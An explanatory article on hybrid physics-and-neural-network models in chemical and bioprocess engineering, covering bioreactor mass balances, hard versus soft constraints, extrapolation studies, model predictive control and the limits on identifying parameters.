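# Does built-in domain structure make learned systems easier to control and verify?

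## What it means to build domain knowledge into a learned system

Hybrid modelling, which control engineers tend to call grey-box modelling, combines equations that people already trust with a component fitted to data. The learned component is usually a neural network, a flexible mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by comparing the function's outputs with examples. Chemical engineers began to publish hybrid models in the early 1990s, and researchers in hydrology, fluid dynamics and robotics now build them too. They do so partly because a network alone needs a lot of data and may break rules as basic as the conservation of mass, while equations alone often leave out something that matters. They also hope that if people wrote part of a system themselves and training cannot change that part, the whole will be easier to predict, steer and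 check than a system learned from end to end.

Whether built-in domain structure makes a learned system easier to control and verify depends on what knowledge the designers build in and where in the system they put it. A tank of microbes is a simple example of these choices.

### A bioreactor with one unknown

One of the earliest hybrids comes from Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*. They modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank in which microbes grow while a pump adds nutrient solution and nothing leaves. Let X be the concentration of cells in grams per litre, F the flow of feed in litres per hour and V the volume of liquid in the tank. Then

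dX/dt = μ·X − (F/V)·X

The first term is growth, and the second is dilution, since the same cells spread through more liquid as the tank fills. Everything in the equation follows from conservation of mass except μ, the specific growth rate, which is the grams of new cells that each gram of existing cells produces per hour. This rate depends on the food supply and the state of the organism in ways that nobody can derive from first principles, so Psichogios and Ungar used a neural network to estimate it and kept the rest of the equation fixed.

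No instrument in the tank measures μ directly. Training therefore compares predicted with measured concentrations and traces the error back through the equation to the network's weights, as *From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling* (Agharafeie, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes. In the first study, which used synthetic data, the hybrid extrapolated better than a plain network and needed far fewer examples. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities, did better than the hybrid when a detailed mechanistic model existed, but the hybrid did better when that model was incomplete or unreliable.

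Suppose the tank holds 10 g/L of cells, the network outputs μ = 0.2 per hour, and F/V is 0.05 per hour. Growth adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 g/L per hour and dilution removes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the concentration rises by 1.5 g/L per hour.

When X is zero, both terms vanish, whatever finite number the network produces. The model therefore predicts no growth when there are no cells, even if the network is badly trained or has random weights.

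The full model contains a second and less obvious guarantee. Tipireddy, Perdikaris and colleagues (2019), in *A comparative study of physics-informed neural network models for learning unknown dynamics*, use the same reactor and write out the balance for the substrate S, the food that the cells consume. With k for the grams of substrate that go into each gram of cells, and S_in for the concentration in the feed, it is

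dS/dt = −k·μ·X + (F/V)·(S_in − S)

The same μ appears in both equations with opposite signs. Multiply the equation for X by k, add the two, and μ cancels:

d(k·X + S)/dt = (F/V)·(S_in − k·X − S)

The network sets how fast food turns into cells, but it cannot create cells from nothing. The total amount of food, eaten and uneaten, therefore follows a law that does not depend on the network.

The network can still output nonsensical growth rates. With μ = 5 per hour, the cells would double about every eight minutes and their concentration would rise at 49.5 g/L per hour; with μ = −1, it would fall at 10.5 g/L per hour. The equations permit both, and they also permit growth after the substrate has run out. If the network outputs 0.2 when S is zero and the feed supplies less substrate than the cells consume, the model drives the substrate concentration below zero. The combined balance still holds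 exactly, because surplus cells offset the negative substrate. An engineer who wants growth to stop when the substrate runs out has to add that constraint, for instance by multiplying the network's output by S. The Haldane formula, which Tipireddy and colleagues used to generate their data, satisfies this constraint. Its growth rate is zero without substrate, rises as substrate becomes available, and falls again when there is so much that it inhibits the cells.

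### Where structure can go

The bioreactor model is a *serial* hybrid, in which the network supplies an unknown quantity and the equations use it to compute a prediction. The same knowledge could be built in at other points, and the guarantees depend on where it is built in.

In a *parallel* hybrid, the equations make a complete prediction and the network adds a correction to it. Wang and Yu (2021), in *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems*, write this as the sum of the two outputs. For the bioreactor, a textbook growth formula might predict 12 g/L and the network might subtract 0.4. But if the equations predict zero cells, the network can still add 0.3, so the guarantee of the serial version no longer holds. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, add that such a model generally extrapolates poorly, because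 the correction can't be relied on outside the range of the training data.

A network's correction can enter a model before or after the balance equations, and its position affects which physical errors the model can make. Thompson and Kramer (1994), in *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, modelled a penicillin fermentation with a network that corrected a simple growth-rate formula, and then fed the corrected rate into the mass balances. Because the balances come after the correction, an error in it cannot produce cells from nothing. Hur, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling*, put the correction after the balances. Their most structured model tracks cells, substrate, product and the lag before growth starts, and adds a small network term directly to the rates of change of the first three.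 They scale that term down to a hundredth or a tenth, but no part of the formula forces growth to zero when there are no cells.

Knowledge can also enter through the *training loss*, the score that training tries to minimise. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) for the bioreactor would take the time t as its input and output a concentration X̂(t). Its loss has two parts:

loss = average of (X̂ − measured X)² + λ · average of (dX̂/dt − μ·X̂ + (F/V)·X̂)²

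The first part measures how poorly the network's curve fits the data. The second measures how far the curve departs from the balance equation at chosen times, and λ sets the weight of this second part.

Domain knowledge can also be built into the network's *architecture*. If the last step multiplies an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 by 0.5, then μ stays between 0 and 0.5 for any weights. If a network N predicts the concentration as X̂(t) = 10 + t·N(t), the curve starts at exactly 10 g/L, because the second term is zero at t = 0. *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) applies this idea to differential equations in general by building the known boundary values into the architecture and leaving the rest of the physics in the loss.

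Engineers can instead leave the network alone and *correct its outputs*. The simplest correction is a cap, such as a limit of 0.5 that reduces a predicted growth rate of 5 to 0.5. When several outputs must satisfy several constraints together, the usual method is projection, which replaces the network's answer with the nearest answer that satisfies them all. Training the network with this step in place can improve its solutions. In *Only Project Once*, Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026) trained a network with penalties alone and added a repair step afterwards. The outputs satisfied the constraints almost perfectly but were very poor solutions to the problem. *Pinet* (2025) reports that projection gave the same constraint violation whether it was included in training or added afterwards, but including it in training improved the quality of the solutions by an order of magnitude.

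Finally, a *check outside the model* can determine whether anyone should use its output. Agharafeie and colleagues credit Schubert and co-workers with the first such check on a hybrid bioreactor model. For a real baker's yeast process, Schubert's group used a small set of hand-written rules to identify the process conditions under which the network's predictions were reliable. A runtime validator checks actions instead, and might refuse a proposed feed rate and hand the decision to a human operator. In practice, checks and corrections overlap. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes a layer that filters each proposal before anything acts on it and also takes part in training. Its guarantee requires certain conditions on the layer's own settings but does not depend on the network's architecture, so an engineer can rely on the layer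 without understanding the network.

Hur and colleagues also tested adding domain knowledge through the training data. They generated artificial growth curves from known equations, trained an ordinary network on them, and then continued training on real experiments. The resulting network was as accurate as the model with the equations built in. This method does not count as imposed structure, because the later training can overwrite what the network learned from the simulations.

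### Hard and soft constraints

A *hard constraint* is a property that holds for every input because of how the model is built. In the serial bioreactor, for example, one hard constraint is that there is no growth without cells. A *soft constraint* is a property that training rewards but does not guarantee.

A standard PINN has only soft constraints. The differential equation is a penalty that applies only during training, so the finished network can violate it, despite the name "physics-informed." Training balances this penalty against the other part of the loss and seldom brings it to zero. The penalty is also an average over chosen points, so a small value doesn't prove that the error is small elsewhere. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) warns of slow drift, in which small violations compound over a long forecast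 until the prediction is physically impossible. Golder, Roy and Hasan (2025), in *DAE-HardNet*, raise the same concern about chains of models in which each takes the previous one's output as its input.

Tipireddy and colleagues' bioreactor experiments show the difference between using equations only to train a network and using them to produce the prediction. They trained one network to give the state of the tank as a function of time, with the balance equations as a penalty, and a second network alongside it to give the growth rate, μ. Then they changed the starting concentrations. The first network reproduced the old run, because its only input was time. The second had learned the growth rate well, and when the researchers put it back into the balance equations and solved them, the result closely matched the new run across a time span twice as long as that of the training data. Both predictions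 relied on the same knowledge and data. The data were simulated and free of noise, so this is a favourable case.

Models with and without built-in equations can have similar test scores, so the scores may not be enough to identify which kind of constraint a model has. Hur and colleagues measured the share of variation that each model explained across 11 sets of microbial growth data. The average was 0.503 for a PINN, 0.521 for their structured model, and 0.494 for a recurrent network with no biological equations.

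Hard constraints are reliable only if they are enforced accurately and are themselves correct. A cap on μ is exact, but a projection that searches for its answer iteratively is exact only if the search succeeds. In one of Aebersold and colleagues' benchmarks, where each input allowed a single correct output, one established repair method met the constraints in about half of cases. DAE-HardNet enforces differential equations through an approximation at neighbouring points, so its guarantee is only as good as that approximation. A hard constraint also applies even when the engineer has specified it incorrectly, and Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that a mistake in the fixed equations will bias the whole model.

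Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a rule for choosing between hard and soft constraints. A physical law remains true when data are scarce, so its enforcement should not depend on how much data the model has seen, and it belongs in the fixed part of the model. Empirical regularities, whose strength depends on evidence, can go into the learned part. Under that rule, the mass balance should be a hard constraint, and a belief that this strain seldom grows faster than 0.5 per hour could reasonably be a soft one.

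### Four properties that structure might improve

Claims that structure makes a system "safer" or "more trustworthy" usually run together several things.

*Predictability* means an observer can say in advance, within some margin, what the system will do. *Controllability* means an intervention has its intended effect. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) treats it as control by a human or another external agent, and links it to observing and changing the system's state. *Verifiability* means someone can prove a stated property for every input in a stated set. The ISO/IEC specification uses "verification" more broadly to include functional testing, but a test covers only the inputs that were tried. *Inspectability* means a human overseer can examine the system's internal quantities and understand them well enough to judge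 whether it is working properly.

The bioreactor model can have any of these properties without some of the others. Before training, its weights are random and its forecasts are useless, but we can already prove that it predicts no growth when there are no cells, so it has verifiability without predictability.

If the network is trained only on runs that followed one feeding schedule, its forecasts may be excellent on that schedule but wrong about what happens when someone changes the feed. Suppose the plant uses the network to plan, and an operator triples the feed, so that F/V goes from 0.05 to 0.15. If the network continues to output μ = 0.2, the model predicts that the cell concentration will still rise, by 0.5 g/L per hour. But if the extra food inhibits the cells and the true growth rate falls to 0.1, the concentration drops by 0.5 g/L per hour. Golder and colleagues found a similar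 problem in a purely mathematical case, where they trained networks to find the two solutions of a quadratic equation from its coefficients. An ordinary network predicted the first solution almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. For the rate at which that solution changes as a coefficient changes, its R² was −4.1, far worse than always guessing the average. A PINN did little better on that measure, at −1.4, and a network with hard constraints scored 1.0 on both.

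An operator can also control the system without understanding how the network reaches its outputs. Closing the feed valve stops the supply of food whatever the network computes, so the operator doesn't need to know why it computed a μ of 0.31.

A learned system can be easy to inspect but hard to verify, or the reverse. The growth rate has a unit and a familiar range, so an operator who sees 5 per hour on a display knows at once that something is wrong, but no one has proved that the network will never output 5. Capping the rate at 0.5 guarantees that it won't, but doesn't explain why the network output 0.31. The display can also mislead, because a learned number labelled "growth rate" can absorb errors from other parts of the equations and then no longer measure growth.

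People disagree about what building in domain knowledge achieves. Some argue that the more of a system people fix in advance, the less room the learned component has to do something unforeseen, and the easier the whole system becomes to predict, control and check. Others argue that structure moves the opacity elsewhere. In their view, the equations are easy to understand because the difficult part is now in the network, which can distort or cancel what the equations contribute. A third group argues that data and scale should replace structure, because hand-written knowledge is always incomplete and a large enough system with enough data will learn the domain better than anyone can write it down.

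## The case that structure constrains: three decades of process engineering

Chemical and control engineers try to fix as much of a model in advance as they can because experiments are expensive and a bad prediction can spoil a batch. They also relied on mass and energy balances long before they used neural networks. Bradley, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the integration between first-principles and data-driven modeling*, list the profession's objections to using a neural network on its own. It extrapolates poorly, it is hard to interpret, its errors have no bound, and its predictions may violate physical constraints. Hybrid modelling is meant to address these objections by giving the network less to learn.

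### What the balances leave to learn

Suppose an engineer wants to forecast the cell concentration in the bioreactor over ten hours. A network without equations has to learn how the starting conditions and the whole feeding schedule determine the outcome. If the pump has two settings and can be changed hourly, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible schedules, and nothing in the network's design ensures that what it learns from one applies to another. In the serial hybrid, the balances account for feeding and dilution, and the network supplies only the growth rate μ. That rate depends on current conditions in the tank, such as the amount of substrate, so every hour of every run adds information about the same relationship.

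Engineers can also compare the curve with measurements. Rearranging the balance for cells gives

μ ≈ (change in X per hour) / X + F/V

If the concentration rises from 10 to 11.5 g/L in an hour while F/V is 0.05, then μ was about 1.5/10 + 0.05 = 0.2 per hour. An engineer can plot these estimates beside the network's output, see where the two disagree, and cap the rate at what the organism can plausibly achieve. Measurement noise limits this check, since an error of 0.2 g/L in each reading could put the estimate anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.24. Schweidtmann and colleagues warn of a similar problem in training, where a hybrid can fit the measured concentrations well and still get their rates of change badly wrong.

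Their review also works through the saving in experiments. Suppose an output y depends on three factors, and an engineer tries a low and a high setting of each in every combination. That takes 2³ = 8 experiments. Now suppose the engineer already knows how the third factor acts:

y = x₃/(x₃ + p) · f(x₁, x₂)

Here p is a constant and f is the network. Only two factors remain to be explored, which takes four experiments. The number of experiments saved grows quickly with the number of factors, which matters because one 250 mL culture of mammalian cells costs several hundred dollars.

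The formula also determines which inputs the model can extrapolate in. Because x₃ never enters the network, the model can predict at untried values of x₃, provided the formula still holds there. The formula doesn't help it extrapolate in x₁ or x₂. If a known formula instead combines x₁ and x₂ into a single quantity first, and the network then predicts y from that quantity and x₃, the engineer still needs fewer experiments. But the network is extrapolating as soon as either of its inputs leaves the range of the training data.

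The bioreactor model can forecast well under a feeding schedule unlike any in its training data, as long as the substrate concentration stays within the range covered by that data. Outside that range, the network's growth rate is unreliable, and the balances carry its error into the forecast. Engineers therefore try to map a *validity domain*, the set of inputs for which they can trust the network. The simplest map records the lowest and highest value of each input, but it ignores combinations. If the training runs were either hot and dilute or cool and concentrated, this map would include a hot and concentrated run, even though the training data had none like it. A convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents around the training points, excludes many such combinations, but it can still enclose regions with no data.

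None of this helps if the fixed equations are wrong. With enough data, a flexible network can eventually learn behaviour its designers did not expect, while a hybrid may be unable to represent it. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore advise engineers to start with only the knowledge they are sure of, add the rest piece by piece, and compare each version with the first.

### From one reactor to a research field

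Two years after Psichogios and Ungar's bioreactor model, Thompson and Kramer published a model of penicillin production. They relied on a simple growth formula for predictions where training data were missing, and they imposed inequality constraints while fitting the parameters. The model needed less data than a plain neural network and extrapolated more reliably.

Control engineers use "grey-box" more broadly than "hybrid". The term includes physical equations completed with empirical formulas, and networks whose internal connections follow the layout of a plant. *Control Lyapunov barrier function-based predictive control of nonlinear systems* describes one such network, which keeps only those of the usual connections that match known links within the process. By the time Schweidtmann and colleagues reviewed the hybrid literature, it had passed 150 publications, but they still complained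 that other disciplines underrated or had not noticed it.

### A centrifuge outside its training range

Zhai, Ehret and colleagues (2024) directly compare the main designs in *Enhancing decanter centrifuge process design with data-driven material parameters in multi-compartment modeling*. A decanter centrifuge is a spinning drum that separates solids from liquid. The solids settle against the wall, a screw pushes them out at one end, and the clarified liquid leaves at the other. Manufacturers usually design these machines with simplified models and then run long pilot experiments to find their own correction factors.

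Zhai and colleagues started from a physical model that divides the drum into compartments linked by mass balances. Two of its quantities are hard to measure in a working machine: how much the particles slow each other down as they settle, and how much the screw compacts the sediment. In the serial hybrid, a network estimated a correction for the first and a value for the second, and the physical model used both to calculate its output. In the parallel hybrid, a network corrected the physical model's output. A third network, with no physics, predicted the solids content directly from the material and five operating conditions.

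The data were 238 measurements from a laboratory machine, with limestone, PVC or milk calcium suspended in water. On randomly withheld measurements, the three learned models were about equally accurate, and all were more accurate than the physical model alone. The researchers then retrained the models on 101 measurements from a narrow band of centrifugal forces and tested them outside it. The band ran from 178 to 280 times gravity for limestone and from 547 to 906 times gravity for the other two materials.

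For the clarified liquid, the plain network now did much worse and predicted negative solids contents, which the balances in the serial hybrid rule out. The serial hybrid's error stayed close to its level in the first test. The parallel hybrid's error was between the other two, but for milk calcium it predicted that the liquid would get dirtier above 800 times gravity, when stronger spinning should make it cleaner. At very low forces the liquid should leave the machine almost as dirty as it entered, and only the serial hybrid reproduced this.

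The differences were smaller for the sediment, where the solids content follows a simpler trend, and every model failed on a few limestone measurements at 11 times gravity. The study also used only one small machine and held back only one operating condition. Still, it supports the engineers' case on an important point, because designs that behaved very differently outside their data had shown no meaningful difference in accuracy on the ordinary test.

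Critics can also cite this study. The settling correction had to grow with the flow rate, and Zhai and colleagues suspect it partly compensated for the physical model's simplified description of how liquid moves through the drum. The correction improved the predictions, but it no longer described settling alone.

### How much knowledge to build in

Narayanan, Luna and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding more structure helps further. In *Hybrid Models Based on Machine Learning*, they built a series of models of a cell culture, from fully data-driven to fully mechanistic. *Hybrid Modeling for On-Line Fermentation Optimization and Scale-Up* (Albino and colleagues, 2024) describes seven models in the series. The five hybrids between the two extremes added, in turn, rates of accumulation, mass balances, rates per cell, separate growth and death rates, and kinetic formulas.

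Under familiar conditions, all the models did reasonably well but needed different amounts of data. Mariana Albino told GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, that the data-driven model needed 50 training runs and the mechanistic one only 10, though the mechanistic model had a larger error. The best hybrid needed 30. The data-driven model did badly on feeding profiles absent from the training data, even with 50 runs. The best model in both tests had the mass balances built in and used the network to estimate rates per cell. Hybrids with more built-in knowledge needed more training data to do equally well. The fully mechanistic model also extrapolated well, and with 30 training runs only the best hybrid beat it.

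Kailasanathan, Sivaram and Mansouri (2025), in *Cell culture process dynamics and metabolic flux distributions using hybrid models*, repeated the exercise on 33 real cultures of hamster cells, a standard host for making therapeutic proteins. They set five cultures aside for testing. If Y is a measured concentration and X_v the density of living cells, their models ask the network for progressively narrower quantities:

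- Level 0: the next value of Y itself.
- Level 1: α, where dY/dt = α.
- Level 2: β, where dY/dt = β + inflow − outflow.
- Level 3: γ, where dY/dt = γ·X_v + inflow − outflow.
- Level 4: as level 3, but with separate rates for the growth and death of cells.

The mean squared error was about 0.0064 at level 0, 0.0055 at level 1, 0.0050 at level 2, 0.0025 at level 3 and 0.0035 at level 4. By far the largest improvement came at level 3, which makes consumption and production proportional to the number of cells. Level 4 adds cell death, which is biologically accurate, but its predictions were worse than those at level 3. The balance for living cells depends only on growth minus death, so counts of living cells cannot show how much of each took place. Kailasanathan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a more complex model needs more data to train well.

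Extra structure can therefore do harm if it is false, which is how Narayanan and colleagues explain the poor accuracy of their fully mechanistic model, or if it is true but introduces quantities that cannot be estimated reliably from the data. Several members of Narayanan's team, and von Stosch from the 2024 review, have worked at DataHow, a company in Zurich, so much of the favourable literature comes from a small group of people. This makes the Danish replication useful, though it had only five test cultures and did not test extrapolation.

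A third comparison, by Rogers and co-workers, suggests that an operator who relies on a hybrid model's margins of error may trust the wrong model. As Albino and colleagues report, the team trained three hybrids on one-litre fermentations and used them to predict five-litre ones under a temperature change that was new to the models. The hybrid with an intermediate amount of built-in knowledge predicted best. The one with the most knowledge was less accurate but gave narrower margins of error, which Schweidtmann and colleagues call false confidence.

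### How much freedom to give the network

Engineers also have to decide how flexible the learned component should be. *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues, 2026) studies this on a pilot-scale crystalliser at the Technical University of Denmark. Operators load the tank with 150 to 200 kg of citric acid solution, lower the pressure and heat the tank with steam, evaporating water until crystals form. They keep adjusting the steam, vacuum and stirring to stop the tank from foaming over, so no two batches follow the same path.

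The physical model has two main terms. Evaporation is proportional to the difference between the water's vapour pressure and the pressure in the vessel, and heating is proportional to the difference between the steam's temperature and the liquid's. The researchers compared several ways to improve these terms with data. One multiplied them by correction factors that were linear functions of temperature and water content, and another computed those factors with a small neural network. A third kept the equations' form but learned the vapour pressure and the steam temperature as polynomials. A fourth replaced both terms with a network.

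They withheld each of their seven batches in turn, made every design choice using the other six, and only then tested the model on the withheld batch. The table gives the combined error in temperature and mass, in hundredths, with the standard deviation across withheld batches.

| Model | Error in training | Error on withheld batches |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model alone | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Linear correction factors | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
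| Neural correction factors | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Polynomials inside the equations | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |
| Network in place of both terms | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |

The network that replaced both terms fitted the training batches best, but its error more than doubled on new ones. The linear corrections did almost as well on new batches as on old ones. With only seven batches, the gap between the linear and neural corrections (1.88 against 2.27) is too small to show which is better on average. The difference in spread matters more, because the neural corrections did well on some batches and were far off on others, and an operator in the middle of a new batch can't know whether the correction is working.

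Villumsen and colleagues attribute the result to how the models extrapolate. Outside the training data, a linear factor keeps the same slope, so an engineer can work out in advance what it will do, even though it may be wrong. A neural factor can bend in ways that the training batches never tested. The networks had only one or two layers with at most eight units in each, so even a small network can have too much freedom when it has only six batches to learn from.

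The polynomials show that the position of the learned part also matters. They had few coefficients, but they fed into nonlinear physical relations that can magnify small errors. As a result, they performed worse than a network that replaced both the evaporation and heat input terms. A version that kept the physical evaporation term and learned only the heat input did about as well as the neural corrections.

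Linear corrections are not always preferable. Zhai and colleagues had many more measurements, and their serial network extrapolated well. Villumsen and colleagues suggest that their physical model already captured most of what happens in the tank and needed only a modest adjustment. The physical model's typical error in predicting the start of crystallisation was 8.6 minutes, against 6.7 for the linear hybrid. A reasonable rule is to give the learned component enough freedom to represent what the equations leave out, but no more than the data can support.

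### Planning with a model

A forecast becomes more useful when a controller can act on it. In *model predictive control*, a computer uses a model to plan ahead and revises the plan as new measurements arrive. Each cycle has the same steps:

1. Measure the current state of the process, and estimate whatever the sensors cannot measure.
2. Use the model to predict what a proposed sequence of actions, such as feed rates for the next ten hours, would do.
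3. Score the prediction, for instance by its distance from a target plus a charge for large changes in the feed.
4. Search for the sequence with the best score that respects every limit, such as the capacity of the pump.
5. Carry out only the first action, then measure again and start over.

Frequent replanning corrects many small model errors, but not all of them. The search selects actions with good predicted results, including some that look good only because the model is wrong about them. Schweidtmann and colleagues describe one protection, making the validity domain a limit in step 4 so that the controller cannot choose a plan that takes the network far outside its training data.

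Step 4 must also finish before the next action is due, and here the form of the model matters. Take the bioreactor with 10 g/L of cells and a growth rate of 0.2 per hour, and write D for F/V. Treating the rates as constant over one hour, the model predicts

X_next = 10 + 2 − 10·D = 12 − 10·D

If the target is 11 g/L, the squared error is (1 − 10·D)², a parabola with its minimum at D = 0.1. If the pump cannot go above 0.08, the best choice is 0.08 and the prediction is 11.2 g/L. The network's calculation of the growth rate may be very complicated, but it contributes only one number to this decision, and the action D enters only through the known dilution term.

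If a network takes D as an input and predicts the next concentration directly, the score can have several local minima. A solver that moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest, and its answer then depends on where it started. Engineers can run it from many starting points, but that takes time and may still miss the best plan.

The hybrid's advantage shrinks over a longer horizon. The concentration after one hour depends on the first feed rate, and the second feed rate multiplies that concentration, so the two decisions no longer have separate effects. The first feed rate also changes the substrate, which changes the network's next growth rate. A common remedy is to start from the previous plan, treat the effect of small changes as linear, solve that easier problem and repeat. A stricter remedy is to make the whole model linear in both the state and the action. With a quadratic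 score and linear limits, any local minimum is then also the global minimum, whatever the horizon, but the model may describe the reactor less well.

### Networks built for the optimiser

*Input-convex neural networks* are a compromise. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so it has no false valleys. A line is convex and so is a bowl. One layer of such a network computes

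z_next = σ(W·z + V·u + b)

where u is the action, z is the output of the previous layer, W, V and b are learned, and σ is a fixed function. As *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* (2024) explains, convexity requires that the weights between layers are never negative and that σ is convex and never decreases. The reason is simple. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, adding a linear term such as V·u keeps it convex, and so does applying σ. Every layer therefore preserves the property, whatever values training finds. The network can represent fewer functions as a result, and the direct connections from the input, V·u, restore part of what it loses.

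A convex network does not make every control problem convex. If the network predicts u² and the target is 1, the squared error, (u² − 1)², has two minima, at u = 1 and u = −1. The method works when the objective rises with the prediction, as it does when the controller minimises cost or energy use. For plans that cover several steps, a higher predicted state at one step must also never lower the prediction at the next, because each prediction becomes an input to the one after it.

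*Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023) applied input convexity to a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. On an optimisation problem from a real solar power system at LHT Holdings in Singapore, the method was at least four times as fast with this network as with a conventional one. *Input Convex Lipschitz RNN* (2024) adds a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes, so that sensor noise cannot distort the prediction too much. According to the paper, enforcing either convexity or this limit carelessly can undermine the other.

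Engineers impose a mass balance because it is true of the reactor, but they often impose convexity because it makes the model easier to optimize. No convex function can rise and then fall, as the growth rate does under the Haldane formula. A convex model of that growth rate would miss the peak, which may be where operators want to run the plant. The solver would still find the best plan according to the model, but that plan might work poorly in the reactor.

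### Use in working plants

Hybrid models have been slow to reach factories, given how long researchers have studied them. Albino and colleagues found many uses in predicting and monitoring fermentations but few in controlling them, and they rate the technology's readiness as low. Part of the background is that much of the biochemical industry has yet to fully digitalise its operations (*Navigating industry 4.0 and 5.0*, 2024).

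The control applications that Albino and colleagues do describe are encouraging. Dors and co-workers used a hybrid model to calculate the feed rate for a fermentation, and the process became more stable. They weighted the network's output by how much training data existed near the current state of the process, so the physical model counted for more in unfamiliar conditions. Jenzsch and co-workers also used a hybrid to control the feed, and successive batches became more alike.

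Moving a process to larger equipment is another promising use, since every manufacturer has to extrapolate in this way. Bayer and co-workers built a hybrid model from cultures in 300 mL flasks and recalibrated it with only three runs in a 15-litre reactor. It then predicted cell behaviour and product formation at the larger scale, even when they changed the temperature and feed partway through a run. Albino and colleagues found no published case of the same approach at industrial scale. *Hybrid Modeling of CHO Cell Culture Using Physics Informed Neural Networks* comes closer to industry, using data from Pfizer bioreactors of several sizes. It reports better accuracy and extrapolation than either a physical or a data-driven model alone, but its equations are only soft constraints.

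The benefits in these accounts are steadier processes, more consistent batches and fewer experiments. These are real advantages for a plant, but researchers measured them on the process itself and did not test whether operators found a hybrid controller easier to understand, supervise or override.

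## The case that structure only moves the opacity

A hybrid model looks easier to supervise than a plain network largely because it contains quantities an engineer recognises, such as a growth rate or a settling speed. Critics object that training can give such a quantity a false value without making the predictions any worse. Most of these critics build hybrid models themselves. Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, argue that a black box should not be able to hide mistaken physics, but in many common designs it can.

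### Why the data cannot settle the parameter

Take a tank of hot water cooling in a room. Let x be the number of degrees by which the water is warmer than the room, and suppose an engineer models it as

dx/dt = −k·x + g(x)

The first term is the heat lost through the walls, with an unknown constant k per hour. The second is a neural network that can take any shape and covers whatever the first leaves out. Training adjusts both k and the network until the predicted temperatures match the thermometer readings.

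Now choose any other value k′, and replace the network's function with g′(x) = g(x) + (k′ − k)·x. The new model is

−k′·x + g′(x) = −k′·x + g(x) + k′·x − k·x = −k·x + g(x)

The right-hand side has not changed, so the predicted temperatures have not changed either. Neither more data nor a perfect thermometer would help, because the two models predict the same value for every possible reading of x. Statisticians say that k is not *identifiable*, meaning that the data do not determine its value uniquely. Adding the network creates this problem, since a single cooling curve is enough to find k in the equation without it.

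The same thing can happen in more complicated hybrids, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) explains. Let θ be the physical parameters and φ the network's weights, and let J(θ) be the smallest prediction error that any choice of φ can achieve for a given θ. If the network is flexible enough, J(θ) is about equally small for every θ, so minimising it gives no reason to prefer one value to another. The θ at which training stops then depends on accidents such as the starting weights. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Tolou and colleagues, 2024) connects this problem to an established result about generative models, which produce data from hidden variables. The result is that the data do not determine those variables without further conditions.

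### What happens when someone changes k

Suppose the true value of k is 0.5 and the equation leaves nothing out, so g should be zero, but training stops at k = 2 and g(x) = 1.5x. The fitted model then gives −2x + 1.5x = −0.5x, which is exactly right. Water that starts 40 degrees above room temperature is 24.3 degrees above it an hour later, both in the model and in the tank.

The engineer plans to add insulation that will halve the heat lost through the walls, and halves k in the model to see the effect. The real tank will cool at 0.25x and be 31.2 degrees above room temperature after an hour. The model gives −1·x + 1.5x = +0.5x, so it predicts that the water will warm with no heater, reaching about 66 degrees above room temperature in that hour.

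That failure is the safer kind because nobody would believe the forecast. If training had instead stopped at k = 0.7 and g(x) = 0.2x, the model with k halved would predict cooling at 0.15x. After four hours it would put the water at 22 degrees above room temperature, when the true figure would be 14.7. Both figures come from ordinary cooling curves, so an engineer would have no obvious reason to doubt the wrong one. In general, if the fitted value is k̂, halving it makes the predicted rate wrong by (k̂ − 0.5)/2 times x. The error is zero until k is changed, so no test on the original tank could have revealed the problem before someone used k, the model's most readable number, to decide what to do.

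This argument applies only to hybrids in which an adjustable parameter and a flexible function can have the same effect on the model's predictions. In Psichogios and Ungar's bioreactor, the growth rate is the only unknown, so measured concentrations can determine it. If the dilution rate F/V were also unknown and the engineer measured only cells, the measurements could not determine either rate, because adding 0.1 to both leaves the predicted cell concentration unchanged.

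### What training does in practice

Adding an unrestricted network to a physical equation can make the equation's fitted parameters much less accurate. In *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) simulated several systems, so they knew the true parameters. In one, two chemicals spread across a surface and react. The parameters were off by 0.17% on average when they fitted the complete equation alone, and by 25.4% when they added an unrestricted network, although the network had nothing to contribute. The forecasts were still much better than those of a purely data-driven model.

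An unrestricted network can also make the fitted parameters more accurate. When Yin and colleagues left the reaction terms out of the equation and fitted it without a network, the parameter error was 67.6%, because the spreading rates had to account for the missing reactions. Adding a network to account for those reactions instead reduced the error to 8.4%.

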